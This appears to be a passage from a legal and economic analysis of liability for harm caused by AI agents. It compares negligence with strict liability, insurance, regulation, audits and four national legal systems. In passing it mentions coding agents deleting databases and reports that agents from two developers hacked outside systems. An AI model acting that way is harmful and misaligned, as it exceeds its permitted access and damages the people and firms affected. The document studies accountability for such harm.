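A developer that supplies the underlying AI model to other companies may pay nothing for their accidents. It still has some reason to make the model safer, because those companies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how strong that reason is when one developer supplies several competing firms. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers, and they alone pay for accidents.

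In Tsoy's equations, each firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the total effective amount of safety training, a is the unit's cost with a perfectly trained AI model, b is how much accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If the firms do some of the training themselves, they bring N to a level proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). When β = 1, N is proportional to the square root of b, so doubling what accidents cost the firm, for example through higher fines, raises safety training by 41% and cuts accidents by 29%.

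The limits on claims for financial loss matter because b includes only costs that reach the firm. If 40 clients lose $200,000 and cannot sue anyone, their loss affects b only through any business they take elsewhere. Even a developer that responds perfectly to its customers' wishes would ignore the rest of that loss.

Tsoy finds that the developer may spend too little on preventing even the losses its customers bear. The negotiated fee gives it only part of the value its safety work creates, and each customer negotiates alone, though together they would gain by paying for more. Competition between the customers increases safety spending, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In an extension of the analysis, making the developer liable as well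 leads to a similar outcome. If that result holds, whether the victim can sue at all may matter more than which company in the chain the victim can sue. The analysis assumes identical firms and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to warn that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law doesn't hold liable will tend to spend too little on preventing it. For example, an employee who approves an agent's last step may be blamed, while the company that designed the faulty memory system behind that step is not.

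### Herbosch's defence of existing law

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses similar economic reasoning to argue that tort law should be refined rather than replaced. On this view, AI agents resemble other complicated products. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and they can spread the cost through their prices. A shorter version, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), gives the same explanation.

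The argument applies differently to people who choose to use an agent and people who don't. A deployer that knows an agent's weaknesses can restrict the agent's access or check its work, so the more it knew, the more of the loss it should bear. Suppose the 60 accidents a year happen among 6,000 customers, so each customer has a 1% chance of having an accident that year. If a separate daily backup costs $500 a year and would cut the rebuilding bill from $150,000 to $10,000, it reduces the customer's expected loss by $1,400 a year. A customer that bears its own loss will buy the backup, but one that can recover everything, with no deduction for its own carelessness, has no financial reason to.

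People who do not know that an agent is involved cannot respond in this way, so leaving the loss with them does not prevent harm. Herbosch would generally place that loss on the developer and the deployer. Developers would face something close to strict liability, with an exception for agents whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them.

That exception addresses Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability may lead developers to withhold useful abilities. Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 million a year, gives outsiders another $10 million in benefits and causes $15 million of unavoidable harm. Society gains $5 million by keeping the agent, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $5 million and withdraw the agent. Reducing the liability would keep it on sale but leave victims with uncompensated losses. Herbosch therefore suggests that society could bear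 part of the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies.

#### Accidents with an uncertain cause

Victims often cannot prove that better testing would have prevented their accident. American courts usually require them to show that the lack of testing more likely than not caused their harm. If a company has 60 accidents a year and the testing it skipped would have prevented 40% of them, no victim can meet that standard, and the company pays nothing for the 24 accidents it could have avoided.

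Herbosch would extend the "loss of chance" rule, which American courts mostly confine to medical cases. Each firm would then recover 40% of its $150,000 rebuilding cost, or $60,000. Across 60 accidents that comes to $3.6 million, which equals the rebuilding cost of the 24 avoidable ones, without anyone having to identify which 24 they were.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts may solve the problem without a new rule, because they often accept weaker evidence of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident follows, a court can infer that the carelessness caused it.

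#### The missing claim

Herbosch acknowledges that negligence law sometimes limits claims for purely economic loss and that American product liability excludes them, but does not examine these limits at length because AI leaves them largely unchanged. Yet because of these limits, the 40 clients in Case 1 have no claim against the developer under existing American law. The clients never chose the agent and could not have supervised it, so by Herbosch's reasoning the developer and the deployer should bear the loss. The economic argument is therefore a good defence of existing law for injuries and property damage, but for financial loss it is closer to an argument for changing the law.

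### More agents, or more than a company can pay for

Courts applying negligence law more readily examine how carefully a company acts than how much business it does. If a developer takes every precaution a court would require and then doubles its sales, its agents may cause 120 accidents instead of 60, and the developer still pays for none of them. Under strict liability, it would pay for every accident, so it might sell fewer agents or keep them away from the riskiest tasks.

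Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, considers this a basic weakness of negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reply works for a model so dangerous that nobody should release it, but it is less convincing for an ordinary coding agent, which few courts would call too dangerous to sell even if it occasionally deletes a database.

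Insolvency, however, weakens a developer's reason to invest in safety. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a larger accident costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm, with three possible safety programmes. The last two columns below show the calculated results of each choice under strict liability.

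| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Company's cost plus expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company more reason to take care, because it owes nothing once it has done enough. This holds if courts require the advanced programme, since the company would rather spend $50 million and avoid liability than face an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so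 it would stay with the basic one. On these figures, neither rule would lead the company to choose the comprehensive programme.

Purely financial accidents can also ruin a company. If one fault affects 1,000 firms, the private loss of $350 million would bankrupt many application providers. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a judgment it cannot pay may take greater risks in the meantime, because it needs a large profit to survive and has little left to lose.

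### Reasons not to look for danger

The simple model assumes that a company knows its risks and then compares costs. Ramakrishnan doubts that companies will be as willing to learn their risks if they face liability. Suppose a developer tests its agent and learns that it deletes a database once in 100,000 sessions. The record helps show that the company took safety seriously. It also helps a victim prove that the agent causes such accidents and that the company knew, which may lead a jury to add punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no such record, although a court might find it careless for not testing.

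Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report problems. American AI developers have had far fewer such obligations, and they hold most of the expertise needed to understand their models.

Strict liability would make the developer's knowledge less important and the cause of an accident more important. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that runs a model on its own computers has logs of what the model did, whereas if it publishes the model for anyone to download, a victim may never discover which model was involved. Publishing is the riskier way to release a model, so the riskier choice is harder to connect to an accident. Under negligence, publishing a model without a good reason might at least count as careless.

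Informational harm makes this problem worse, because victims may not notice it. The two organisations that learned of their break-ins only from Anthropic could not have sued until it told them. A developer that cared only about liability would have had a strong reason not to search its records. Anthropic did search and published what it found, though only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, so companies also respond to pressures other than liability.

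Herbosch's partial answer is to treat record-keeping as part of a company's duty, so that a developer without logs would find it hard to show it had been careful. This helps once a victim has sued, but not if the victim doesn't know that anything happened. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay more than the victim's loss if they failed to look for an accident, failed to report it, or had not hired independent investigators. But he does not think any version of liability will remove the problem, and he wants regulators to make developers investigate. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities had begun to appear.

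### Evidence from data breaches

Lawsuits over AI agents are too recent to show whether they change developers' behaviour. Data breaches are the closest comparison, because they also cause informational harm and often leave victims without an obvious financial loss.

Most of the evidence concerns laws that make companies disclose data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. Bockstedt (2019) used breaches recorded between 2005 and 2016 to test whether companies facing stricter sanctions had fewer breaches afterwards, and found that policies that made a breach more expensive were associated with a reduction. Such results are hard to interpret because, as Ramakrishnan points out, higher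 penalties may lead companies to prevent more breaches, or to discover and report fewer.

Lawsuits can also encourage companies to choose responses that are cheaper than improving security. A study of more than 230 federal cases filed between 2000 and 2010, summarised in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Data Breach Litigation*, found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm and more than six times lower when the company had offered victims free credit monitoring. Credit monitoring may help victims, but it does not prevent further breaches.

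*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) found that companies hired more security staff after a breach, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Press coverage and public interest shifted the balance towards security. This is consistent with other research cited by Ramakrishnan, which found that the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. A lawsuit may therefore deter developers more by revealing embarrassing facts than by making them pay, provided that the court lets the claim proceed far enough for the facts to come out.

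Information can improve security even without a penalty. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which companies improved their security after learning they were vulnerable.

Insurers could in theory reward precautions before any accident by charging careful companies less. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers mostly failed to do this. They judged companies by long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. They also lacked reliable evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers supervising breach investigations sometimes did not want that information on record in case of a lawsuit. This is the clearest real example of the problem Ramakrishnan describes.

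American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Being uninsured gives a company more reason to be careful, but it also makes the company's victims less likely to be compensated.

These findings are better evidence that disclosure and publicity have a modest effect than that damages have a strong one. They apply only roughly to AI agents. In most breaches an outside attacker exploits a company's weak defences, whereas an AI developer's own product may cause the harm. Researchers can also compare thousands of companies that hold customer data, but only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models.

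There are more application providers, so they offer a better chance of a proper test. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) collected the dates on which 213,810 companies updated their web server software before and after California's 2002 disclosure law, and compared companies the law covered with those it didn't. A researcher could do the same with the date on which each coding agent began asking for confirmation before a deletion. This would measure precautions directly, without relying on companies to report their accidents.

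### Regulators, fines and audits

A regulator can act before an accident and does not need a victim who was owed a duty of care. It can also demand documents and penalise conduct whose harm is spread over thousands of people. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that regulation should be the main way to govern the most advanced AI, with tort law in support. Lawsuits can take years and cannot make a company pay more than it has. But courts can respond to dangers that no regulator foresaw, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

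Fines can also make up for claims that victims cannot bring. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million. If the safeguard against deletions also removed a 5% annual chance of that fine, it would be worth another $15 million to the developer, as much as society loses from the 60 accidents. But the fine punishes breaches of the Act, so it gives developers no reason to prevent deletions that don't breach it.

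In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies after their agents had hacked outside systems.

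Neither inquiry is likely to do much for victims such as the clients in Case 1. Fines go to the government, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of recovering money for consumers. The inquiries may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents, since both companies had disclosed theirs themselves. A regulator can avoid that only if it makes reporting compulsory or is more lenient with companies that report than with those it catches.

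Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory reporting. They support California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which makes large developers report their risks and safeguards, because regulators and insurers would learn from the reports which precautions work. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage.

Outside auditors might find problems that a company would rather not look for. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The underlying commitments are voluntary, and the companies will pay their own auditors. The commitments could still affect lawsuits because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards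 as strong evidence of carelessness. An audit report could help a firm whose data counts as property to prove its case. In most American states it would not help the 40 clients, because the company owed them no duty.

### The four systems compared

The ranking below covers private claims over accidents like Case 1, with 1 as the best. Rules rank higher the closer they bring a company's expected cost to society's loss. France leads because victims can recover in full from a company they had no dealings with, and its general rule requires fault, which limits the risk of excessive precautions. Germany does better than France for a firm that bought the agent under German law.

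England and the United States give developers similarly strong reasons to invest in safety. English courts are more likely to reject an unfair liability cap, which helps injured parties get compensation. American litigation puts more pressure on defendants even when the court enforces the cap, as CrowdStrike's expenses since its 2024 outage suggest.

| System | Compensation | Incentives | Main reason |
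|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 | Firms and clients can both sue a careless stranger, but a supplier's cap binds them both |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | Courts often strike out caps, but clients cannot sue for lost trade alone |
| England | 3 | 4 | Caps must be reasonable, but clients have no claim and data is probably not property |
| United States | 4 | 3 | Courts usually enforce caps and most states refuse the clients' claims, but lawsuits are costly and public |
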